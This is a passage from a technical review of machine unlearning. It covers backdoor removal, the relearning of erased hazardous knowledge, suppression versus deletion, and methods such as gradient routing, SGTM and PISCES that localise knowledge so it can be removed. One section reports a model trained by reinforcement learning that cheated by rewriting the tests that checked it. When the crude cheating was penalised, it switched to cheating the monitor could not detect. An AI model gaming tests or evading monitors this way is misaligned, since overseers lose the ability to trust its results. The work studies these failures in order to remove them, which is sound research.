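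Min, Qin and colleagues also cleaned networks using the true trigger, training them to give the correct labels to triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, these networks had an average ASR of 1.34% before retraining and 2.22% afterwards. To find out why they held up better, the researchers mixed the weights of each cleaned network with those of the backdoored one it came from:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{full}}+t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

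At $t=0$ the mixture is the backdoored network, and at $t=1$ it is the cleaned one. With the ordinary defences, the ASR exceeded 20% when more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. When the cleaning used the true trigger, the ASR was still 2% or less in an even mixture, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored network's share exceeded about 80%. Min, Qin and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, at weights where the ASR is low but which are still close to the backdoored network's. A little retraining then restores the backdoor.

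Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), takes a step toward the backdoored network before calculating each update, and then applies the update to the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\theta+\rho d/\lVert d\rVert}(y\mid x)\right],\qquad d=\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta$$

$\rho$ sets the length of the step. The training pictures include ordinary pictures and pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Suppose a network has a single weight, which is 4 in the backdoored version, and the backdoor works whenever the weight is above 1.4. An ordinary defence may stop at 1.2, because the backdoor no longer raises the loss there. With $\rho=0.5$, PAM calculates the loss at 1.7, where the backdoor still works, and keeps lowering the weight until it is below about 0.9.

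In the ResNet-18 comparison, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after retraining. Clean accuracy was 92.68%, about two points below that of the backdoored network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, and it reached 14.26% for one attack. Stepping back along the path seems to matter, because networks treated with BTI, another defence that trains on the same kind of reconstructed triggers but omits this step, regained their backdoors.

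Resistance to retraining doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone, since even a network trained on the true trigger may only have learned to cancel the signal from its trigger detector. Distance along the path explains how easily a behaviour comes back, but even one that is hard to bring back may have left traces.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly mixes the weights of original and unlearned language models. For much of the path from the original to the unlearned model, the mixture behaves like the original, and strong forgetting begins only near certain points. On the MUSE benchmark, verbatim recall of passages falls before knowledge of their content does. The paper calls this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". However, the mixtures are not stages of training, so the model may not have forgotten in that order.

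### Why language models relearn so quickly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied internal activations to find out why models quickly relearn what was unlearned. They recorded MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set texts and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, with the rest spread across many minor ones.

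Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components. The researchers then measured how much of this movement relearning undid. For a component with direction $v_k$, they calculated

$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{(h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{relearned}})\cdot v_k}{(h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{full}})\cdot v_k}$$

If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some direction and relearning brings it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8. Recovery was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

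Xiao and colleagues derived both patterns mathematically for a simplified model in which training changes the network only slightly. In that model, after $T$ steps of relearning,

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. With $cT=1$, a component with a variance of 4 recovers by 98%, and one with a variance of 0.04 by only 4%. Different texts share the dominant directions, which helps explain why retraining on some forgotten facts also restores others.

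If this account is right, unlearning that acts on minor components should last longer. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forgetting loss. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions. They also tried CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. The table shows accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions after unlearning and after subsequent retraining on a separate set of questions. The original model scored 57.6%.

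| Addition | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 27.3%, then 55.8% |
| MCU | 28.8%, then 53.9% | 26.0%, then 52.0% |
| CIR | 28.0%, then 50.5% | 20.2%, then 37.2% |
| MCU and CIR | 31.7%, then 43.3% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |

MCU alone barely helped, though it should have helped more if dominant components make unlearning fragile. This may be because MCU restricts the loss but not the resulting change in weights, which can still shift the dominant components. The two techniques, which both steer training away from those components, worked much better together. The table thus supports this explanation but doesn't show that dominant components are the only cause.

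*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a more concrete explanation, that unlearning mainly suppresses the standard wording of the answers. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Researchers gave unlearned models the question and the start of the usual answer, "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City ... is". The models produced the right name with high accuracy, although they rarely began such a sentence by themselves. Retraining on any text with similar sentences could restore the opening, and the name would follow. The two explanations are compatible if the shared wording accounts for some of the dominant components.

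### Neurons that hold an answer down

A language model can also stop giving an answer because some neurons have begun to push against it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such neurons in Llama-3.2-3B after it had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated how much neuron $i$ contributes to the probability of the correct answer $y$ by

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

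where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it opposes the answer. Suppose the supporting neurons contribute 10 points to the answer's score. Unlearning could reduce their contribution to 2, or it could leave them alone and add opposing neurons worth −8. The output would be the same.

For most of the unlearning methods tested, opposition to the answer grew more than support for it shrank. With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. New opposition appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens receive information from which others. Hong, Zou and colleagues' swaps also suggested that retrieval had changed, but they traced the change to MLP coefficients.

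Yang, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the correct answer with a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the fact would rank the correct answer higher half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, some later layers did so only about 20% of the time. These layers still distinguished the correct answer from the wrong one, since reversing their rankings would give the correct answer about 80% of the time.

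The same paper's relearning results are harder to interpret because guessing could explain some of them. The researchers retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from zero to 68% for models unlearned with gradient ascent, 48% with gradient difference and 18% with NPO. It started at zero only because the test left out questions that the unlearned model still answered correctly. Each question had three options, so guessing would have given about 33%. The 68% is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge, while the 18% provides no such evidence. When the researchers instead retrained the Llama models on harmless instructions, accuracy did not rise above about 33% for any method, which guessing would explain. The same harmless training raised accuracy to 64% for Qwen-2.5 unlearned with gradient ascent.

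### Answers left in the hidden states

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves that a model's last internal state can still contain an answer even when the output shows no trace of it. The proof uses the fact that output probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores. If a model had only two tokens, with scores of 5 and 3, adding 4 to both would leave their probabilities unchanged. So if moving the state along some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount, information stored along $v$ has no effect on the output.

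Let $S$ be the answer, $R$ the state, $Z$ the token the model produces and $C$ the preceding text. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unevenly the scores respond to a movement along $v$. Under certain assumptions about random variation in the state,

$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $\mu_S$ is the state's average position along $v$ for each answer, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out these positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the random variation around them. Training can bring $\varepsilon$ to zero by changing only the output layer. The output then reveals nothing about the answer, but the lower limit on what the state contains stays the same.

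This shows that such hiding is possible, but it doesn't show that real methods work this way. To look for hiding in real methods, the paper applies its trained probes, which produce answers in words, to each layer. When asked about a news story, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year as 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The probe also produced more hazardous biology information from the RMU model than from the NPO model, although RMU had lowered multiple-choice accuracy further, to 31.2% compared with 42.5% for NPO.

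The comparison lacks a model that never learned the forget set, so we can't tell how many answers a trained probe could guess from such a model. The paper's relearning results have a similar problem. On news articles, the original model scored 56.3 for verbatim recall. A model unlearned with SimNPO scored 13.9, then 78.9 after 75 steps of retraining on part of the forget set. That is higher than the original model's score, so the retraining must have taught the model some of the text. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score avoids both problems by measuring against a reference model.

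The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true deletion, where the model's representation of the knowledge is weaker but still present. For example, a probe might recover an answer half as often as it did before unlearning.

### A trigger with a new target

Unlearning a backdoor can change what the trigger does without deactivating it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues found this in text classifiers and called it trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026). As in clean unlearning, gradient ascent raises the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. In the yellow-square example, a dog with the square might have probabilities of 0.90 for "airplane", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.03 for "dog". Each step then raises the score for "truck" more than twice as much as the score for "dog", and the model may end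 up classifying images with the square as "truck". The ASR still falls to zero because it measures only how often the square produces "airplane".

When a classifier has only two categories, unlearning a backdoor can make the trigger produce the opposite label. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier of film reviews label negative reviews positive. Zhao and colleagues proved that raising the loss for "positive" is then equivalent to training the classifier to answer "negative" whenever the trigger appears. The repair would seem perfect in a test on negative reviews, because "negative" is correct for all of them. Only positive reviews with the trigger would expose the new rule. The researchers therefore insert the trigger into test texts of every category and compare accuracy with that of a retrained clean model. Their own method, Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), weakens the ascent as unlearning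 proceeds.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, give up raising the loss. Their method (TICU) trains a model to treat a text $x$ in the same way with and without the trigger $t$. If $p$ and $q$ are its predictions for the two versions, it minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\left[\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\right]+\lambda_2\left[1-\cos\big(h(x),h(x\oplus t)\big)\right]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{full}}\rVert^2$$

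averaged over the training texts. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean texts. The next two make the predictions and the internal states agree between the versions, and the last keeps the weights close to those of the backdoored model.

TICU did better than the strongest rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. One attack uses a rare sentence structure as its trigger. On film reviews with this structure, a clean Llama-2 model was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 79.4% after TICU and 66.9% after NPO. On news topics with the same attack, TICU failed for Mistral, which was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a clean model. The comparison lists only the strongest rival for each combination, which was never plain gradient ascent, so it doesn't show how often plain gradient ascent shifts a trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*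 reports that gradient ascent on examples containing the real trigger did remove strong backdoors from CLIP, but it often overshot and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The most important part of TICU is the term that keeps the weights near those of the backdoored model. Without it, the share of texts that the trigger sent to the attacker's category rose from 9% to 41% in one setting. But Min, Qin and colleagues found that the backdoor is easiest to restore in networks that stay close to the backdoored one. Chapagain and colleagues measured only outputs, so they can't rule out that their repaired models would relearn the backdoor quickly. They state that the method doesn't guarantee deletion.

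### What a suppressed behaviour does to the analysis

Suppression undermines both main uses of unlearning-based ablation, which are locating a behaviour and finding out what depended on it.

When unlearning hides a behaviour, the changed weights show where the suppressor is. In Yang, Kim and colleagues' experiment, a map of the largest changes would have shown attention components that had begun to oppose the answer, while the neurons that supported it changed little. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, the weights changed so little that the clause was still plainly visible in them after the erasure. With trigger shifting, a researcher who sees the ASR fall to zero might also mistake the changed weights for the place where the backdoor used to be, when some of them now encode the trigger's new meaning.

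Suppressing a behaviour instead of removing it also gives weaker evidence that other behaviours don't depend on it. Suppose the network also uses the backdoor's square detector to recognise yellow trucks. Erasing the detector would lower accuracy on trucks, but cancelling only its effect on "airplane" would leave that accuracy unchanged.

How much a null result is worth depends on the chance $r$ that the unlearning really removed the shared part. Assume that removal would always produce a visible effect and suppression never would. If the experimenter begins with even odds that the two behaviours share a part, the probability of sharing after a null result is

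$$P(\text{shared}\mid\text{no effect})=\frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

With $r=0.95$, this probability is about 5%, which nearly settles the question. With $r=0.3$, it is 41%, close to the starting 50%. The fixed-sentence backdoors that survived when Bouger and colleagues removed other backdoors are a null result of this kind. Without a test that the other backdoors were removed and not just hidden, this result is weak evidence that the surviving backdoors used separate parts of the model from the others.

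If another behaviour changes after unlearning, that is more informative than no change, but both results are ambiguous when the unlearned behaviour was only suppressed. The suppression may directly interfere with the other behaviour. After RMU, for example, words from the forget set disrupted answers to unrelated questions that contained them.

### Suppression as a control point

A defender of the method can reply that suppression is still a causal result. If changing certain weights stops a behaviour, those weights can control it, even if the network stores the behaviour elsewhere. That may be all someone needs to know to switch off a backdoor.

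*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a small network in which a bias can hide a feature. The network computes a score for the feature, adds a fixed number called a bias, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the score is 3 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. With a bias of −1 the outputs are 2 and 0, but with a bias of −4 both are 0. The output no longer shows whether the feature is present, although the score still does. In the experiment, restoring one bias from an earlier copy of the network partly exposed the hidden feature, so the bias did control the behaviour. But when the network's internal representation could also change during training, restoring the bias sometimes had no effect. The paper doesn't claim that language models work in the same way.

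*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses restoration to look for suppression in image classifiers. It identifies the internal features that represent a forgotten category and sets them to their values in the original network. If the classifier recognises the category again, the paper concludes that unlearning had only suppressed those features. But the restored values come from the original network, as in activation stitching, so recovery shows only that the later layers can still use the features. This helps to locate the control point, since the suppression must act at or before the restored layer, but it isn't evidence that the unlearned network kept the features.

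The reply is correct, but a control point reveals less about the original network than a storage location would. The same behaviour can have many control points. Habbati and colleagues could stop a classifier from recognising a category with or without changing its late layers, and Sharma and Trivedi found that three methods had suppressed the same knowledge from three different ranges of layers. The best control point may also depend on the measure. In *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, the layer that minimised the attack success rate was not the one that restored the most useful answers. When unlearning added the suppressor, the original network had nothing there that controlled the behaviour, so the experiment shows only that the behaviour could be disrupted there.

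## Ways to make removal complete enough for analysis

Min, Qin and colleagues found that networks that regain a backdoor after a little retraining have usually kept weights close to the backdoored ones. To get an unlearned model that can stand in for one that never learned the target, an experimenter can change the weights more thoroughly or arrange before training for the target to be stored where it is easy to delete. Either approach has a drawback, which may be extra computation, damage to other abilities, or a model that no longer resembles an ordinary one.

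### Training a new network on the old one's answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested the best result that an unlearning method working on outputs could achieve. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the full model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions hardly differed. When they retrained both on Korean, the full model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. A network trained to copy the same predictions from random starting weights learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. They found the same pattern in a larger model trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

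Since the two copies gave nearly the same answers, the difference must come from the weights they started with. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore unlearn first and distil afterwards:

1. They unlearn the target from the full model with gradient difference, RMU, or a method called maximum entropy, which trains the model to treat every next token as equally likely on forget-set text.
2. They train a new network from random weights to match the unlearned model's predictions on unlabelled text, by minimising the KL divergence between the two.

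In both tasks, the new networks relearned the target more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some were nearly as slow as the reference. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearned model was already poor. It got 62% of additions and subtractions right, down from 87.5%, and still answered 6.8% of the multiplications and divisions it should have forgotten. The model unlearned with maximum entropy got 80% and 1.3% right, respectively.

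A distilled network inherits damage as well as ability, which can distort tests of dependence. If careless unlearning has harmed the recognition of yellow trucks, the new network will also recognise them poorly, and it will look as if recognising them required the backdoor. The unlearned model's predictions can also leak the target. Yang, Kim and colleagues found that some layers of an unlearned model ranked the correct answer below a random wrong one. If the final predictions do the same, a network trained to copy them could learn which answer to avoid. Maximum entropy should leak less because it trains the model towards equal probabilities.

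Distilling into a new network takes about as much training as the original did. Its advantage over training a reference model is that the experimenter needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. To lower the cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues developed UNDO, which resets the weights only partly before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

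Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ is the strength of the reset and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, an unlearned weight of 0.5 and a random weight of −0.2 give 0.2 − 0.012, or about 0.19. Distillation then repairs the damaged network until it has recovered at least 95% of the unlearned model's retained performance or has made one pass through the pretraining data. A stronger reset slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a retrained reference model's resistance to relearning using 60 to 80% of the compute.

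The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model trained on two trillion tokens. Lee, Foote and colleagues could afford only 300 million tokens for the repair, and the model did not recover from the stronger resets:

| Strength of the reset $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (guessing) |

They used a reset of 0.25, which slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge. But once they accounted for the loss of general ability, UNDO was about as good as simpler methods. Repairing the small models after a reset of 0.6 had taken 20 to 35% of the pretraining data, and few outside groups could afford to train a model like Gemma on that share of its data.

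A distilled network can help show what a network can do without the target. But it is a poor guide to where the original network stored the target because, like a separately trained reference model, it has its own internal layout.

### Routing the target to a chosen region

Gradient routing fixes the location before training begins. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Gradient Routing*. Each training example comes with a mask $m$ that determines which neurons can learn from it. At a chosen layer, the network replaces its activations $h$ with

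$$m\odot h+(1-m)\odot\text{stop}(h)$$

where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but passes no gradient back. The two parts add up to $h$, so the prediction stays the same. Only the learning changes: a neuron with a mask value of 1 passes the gradient back to the weights that feed it, and a neuron with a value of 0 blocks it. For the yellow square, the experimenter could add ten filters to the network, let the doctored pictures train only those ten, and delete them at the end.

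The region also learns related knowledge that was not routed to it, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They trained a language model so that the word "California" could affect only one dimension of its internal state in most layers. Afterwards, the words most aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Their explanation is that once the region has useful features, the network also uses them for related text, so training does less to build similar features elsewhere.

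Absorption could help with Yang's forget-closure, because an incomplete list of texts about a theorem might still draw most of the relevant knowledge into the region. In a small model trained on children's stories, routing removed the ability to predict forest stories more thoroughly than retraining without them did, when some of those stories were unlabeled. But absorption also removes things the experimenter meant to keep. If deleting the California dimension made the model worse on Oregon, the experimenter would learn little about how an ordinary model relates the two.

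Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and deleted those neurons. At first the deletion was not selective, raising the loss by 1.687 on the forget set, which consisted of biology texts, and by 1.939 on general text. After 32 steps of repair on general text and 20 steps of retraining on two forget-set examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on the forget set, but only 0.032 above on general text.

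A reader objected that the two kinds of text had been treated differently, because the repair used many different general texts while the retraining repeated the same two biology texts. The researchers accepted the criticism and retrained the model on its ordinary training mixture. The loss on general text nearly returned to its original value, while the loss on the forget set stayed about 0.1 above its own. This is fairer evidence of localisation, although a rare subject may recover more slowly from mixed text anyway. Without a reference model trained on no virology, we can't tell from the remaining gap how complete the removal was.

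### Selective gradient masking

A later version from Anthropic and its fellowship programme does include such a comparison. Blocking the gradient at an activation also disturbs learning in earlier layers, and it leaves a neuron's outgoing weights free to change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore mask the gradients of the weights themselves. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), assigns some attention heads and MLP neurons to the target and treats three kinds of data differently:

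| Training text | Prediction uses | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole network | Only the target region |
| Labelled as safe to keep | The network without the target region | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All |

One test of SGTM used a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Setting the target region to zero removed biology, and the model was then retrained on a mixture of biology and other articles until it knew biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 350. An ordinary model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. By this test, SGTM removes biology about as completely as leaving out the data does.

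The SGTM model might relearn slowly partly because it is weaker in general. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with models whose training was stopped early, and which were no better than it on general text. At first, the SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster than that of the model trained without biology articles, and then it followed the same course. They conclude that part of the knowledge was easier to recover than the rest.

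The method also works when some labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, yet after deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage was under 1% and was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

Shilov and colleagues express side effects as a compute penalty, the share of its training that an ordinary model could skip and still match the ablated model. For SGTM the penalty was 5% on general knowledge but 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained without biology articles had a penalty of only 7% on those subjects. An analyst with only the SGTM model might conclude that these subjects depend heavily on biology, when most of the loss may come from the method. The effect of knowing no biology is uncertain, though,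 because articles on medicine also contain some biology.

### Adding removable parts to an existing model

Training from scratch is impractical for most large models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze an existing model's weights and added two sets of neurons to every MLP, one for wanted behaviour and one for unwanted. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating. They used the attempts it flagged to train only the neurons for unwanted behaviour, and all other attempts to train both sets. They also trained the model on a separate programming task with only the wanted set switched on.

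During training, the model cheated in the crude way on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the unwanted set of neurons brought all forms of cheating close to zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. As a control, Ward and colleagues trained both sets on everything and then deleted the same neurons. The model still cheated about 22% of the time, which shows that the routing mattered and not only the loss of neurons. Penalising the flagged attempts worked worse, because the model switched to a form of cheating that the monitor couldn't recognise.

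This method suits a planted behaviour because the full model, the cut model and the starting model share the same frozen weights. It can't remove knowledge the starting model already had. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts that in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Hazardous text trains only a few designated experts, while general text trains the original ones with the designated experts switched off. This is meant to make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay from disuse. But attention and the other shared weights stay frozen, so deleting the designated experts won't remove any hazardous knowledge those weights contain.

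### Reserving a direction

An experimenter can reserve a direction in the internal state instead of reserving neurons. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) tests this on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a colour into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. During training, an extra term in the loss pulled examples labelled "red" toward a fixed direction. About 83 labels among 96,064 training samples were enough.

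A follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, compares two ways of removing red from the trained network. One projects the red direction out of the state during a run. This raised the reconstruction error for red from zero to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if red turned into middle grey. The error rose slightly for orange and did not rise for purple or lime. Across colours, the error followed the squared cosine between each colour and red, which explained 99% of its variation.

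The other way is to delete the weights that write and read the red dimension. Deleting them also damaged cyan, and the expected pattern explained only 37% of the variation in error. Nothing had stopped the network from using the dimension for other colours, and it had probably encoded cyan, red's complement, at the opposite end.

To isolate the dimension, the experimenters added terms that pushed every colour away from it early in training and let red settle there later. These terms needed no further labels. Deleting the weights then raised the error for red to 0.34, close to the predicted one third, and did not measurably harm cyan. In other ablations too, a concept may be easy to suppress selectively during a run even if deleting the matching weights harms something else.

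Nobody has yet shown that this works in a language model. Attention might bring the concept in from another token, or the model might encode the concept outside the reserved direction.

### Editing the weights that encode a concept

Gradient routing and anchoring require control over training. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, which edits a trained model directly. ConceptVectors showed that damaging one MLP value vector can remove part of a concept. PISCES searches all the value vectors for the concept and is meant to remove it without changing anything else they encode.

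It uses sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Since an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, the same autoencoder can split each vector into features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens clearly belong to the concept, and check the choice by hand. If $m_f^i$ is the strength of feature $f$ in vector $i$ and $\hat m_f$ is its greatest strength in any vector, the edit is

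$$m_f^i\leftarrow-\mu\,\hat m_f\quad\text{if } m_f^i\ge\tau\,\hat m_f$$

PISCES then rebuilds the vector and puts it back into the model. Suppose a "baseball" feature has strengths of 8, 5 and 3 in three vectors. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, the first two become −8 and the third stays at 3. PISCES therefore leaves weak traces of the concept in place. Whenever $\mu$ is above zero, the edited vectors also actively suppress the concept, so the edit does more than remove it.

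Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from two models, one at a time. They tested relearning by retraining the edited models on text that was about the erased concept but did not contain the answers to the test questions. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
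| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

PISCES did the least harm to similar subjects and resisted relearning best. MEMIT resisted almost as well on Gemma, but it had badly damaged much of the model. Relearning still restored half to two thirds of the original accuracy after PISCES, and the test had no reference model to show how much of this was new learning.

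The results also depend on the autoencoder. PISCES did well on golf and baseball, for which it found clear features, and worse on uranium. On eight concepts, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found PISCES and RMU about equally effective at stopping correct answers to open questions. In Gemma, the remaining accuracy was 6.5% after PISCES and 8.2% after RMU. In Llama, it was 5.3% after PISCES and 4.8% after RMU. PISCES's advantage is therefore mainly precision and durability. It also needs less than a fifth of RMU's computation for one concept in Gemma, if the autoencoder is already trained.

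### Whether the result carries over to ordinary networks

| Approach | Best evidence of removal | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a new network | Relearns almost as slowly as a reference model | About the same as the original training | Copies any damage from the unlearning |
| Partial reset (UNDO) | Matches a reference at the strongest setting, in small models | 60–80% of retraining | Loss of general ability if the repair is too short |
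| SGTM | Relearns as slowly as after filtering the data | Training from scratch, with a 5% penalty | Losses in related subjects |
| Removable neurons in a frozen model | Cheating near zero after deletion | Further training with extra neurons | Can't remove earlier knowledge |
| Anchored direction | Red lost and other colours intact, in a tiny network | Training from scratch | Imposes a layout on the network |
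| PISCES | Half to two thirds of accuracy returns | Small, given an autoencoder | Slight losses in similar subjects |

Removal is most complete in networks trained to make it easy, but these networks may not store concepts as ordinary networks do. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used routing to put 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 in the other. An autoencoder trained on only one of these groups could already reconstruct the other well, so an ordinary network evidently shares features between digits. Separating the digits required both routing and a penalty that favoured sparse codes. Someone studying the divided network would find that the two groups hardly depend on each other, because its training had separated them.

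Selective gradient masking has a similar problem. It switches off the target region while training on text labelled as safe to keep, so abilities learned from that text can't come to rely on the region. If they survive when the region is deleted, that is weak evidence that they would be independent of the target in an ordinary model.

The full model also differs from an ordinary one before the deletion. With full masking, Shilov and colleagues' model learned biology so inefficiently that its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. Looser masking lowered this to 30%, but it also left more biology in the model after the deletion, reducing the penalty at that stage from 99% to 88%. An experimenter can measure the initial difference by training an ordinary model on the same data and comparing the two before the deletion.

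An unusual layout spoils a study of where ordinary networks store biology, because the experimenter chose the location. It matters less for Yang's proposal, which only requires a capable model that has never learned a particular theorem. The obstacle to that proposal is size, since the largest model that Shilov and colleagues trained has 254 million weights, probably far too few to prove the theorem.
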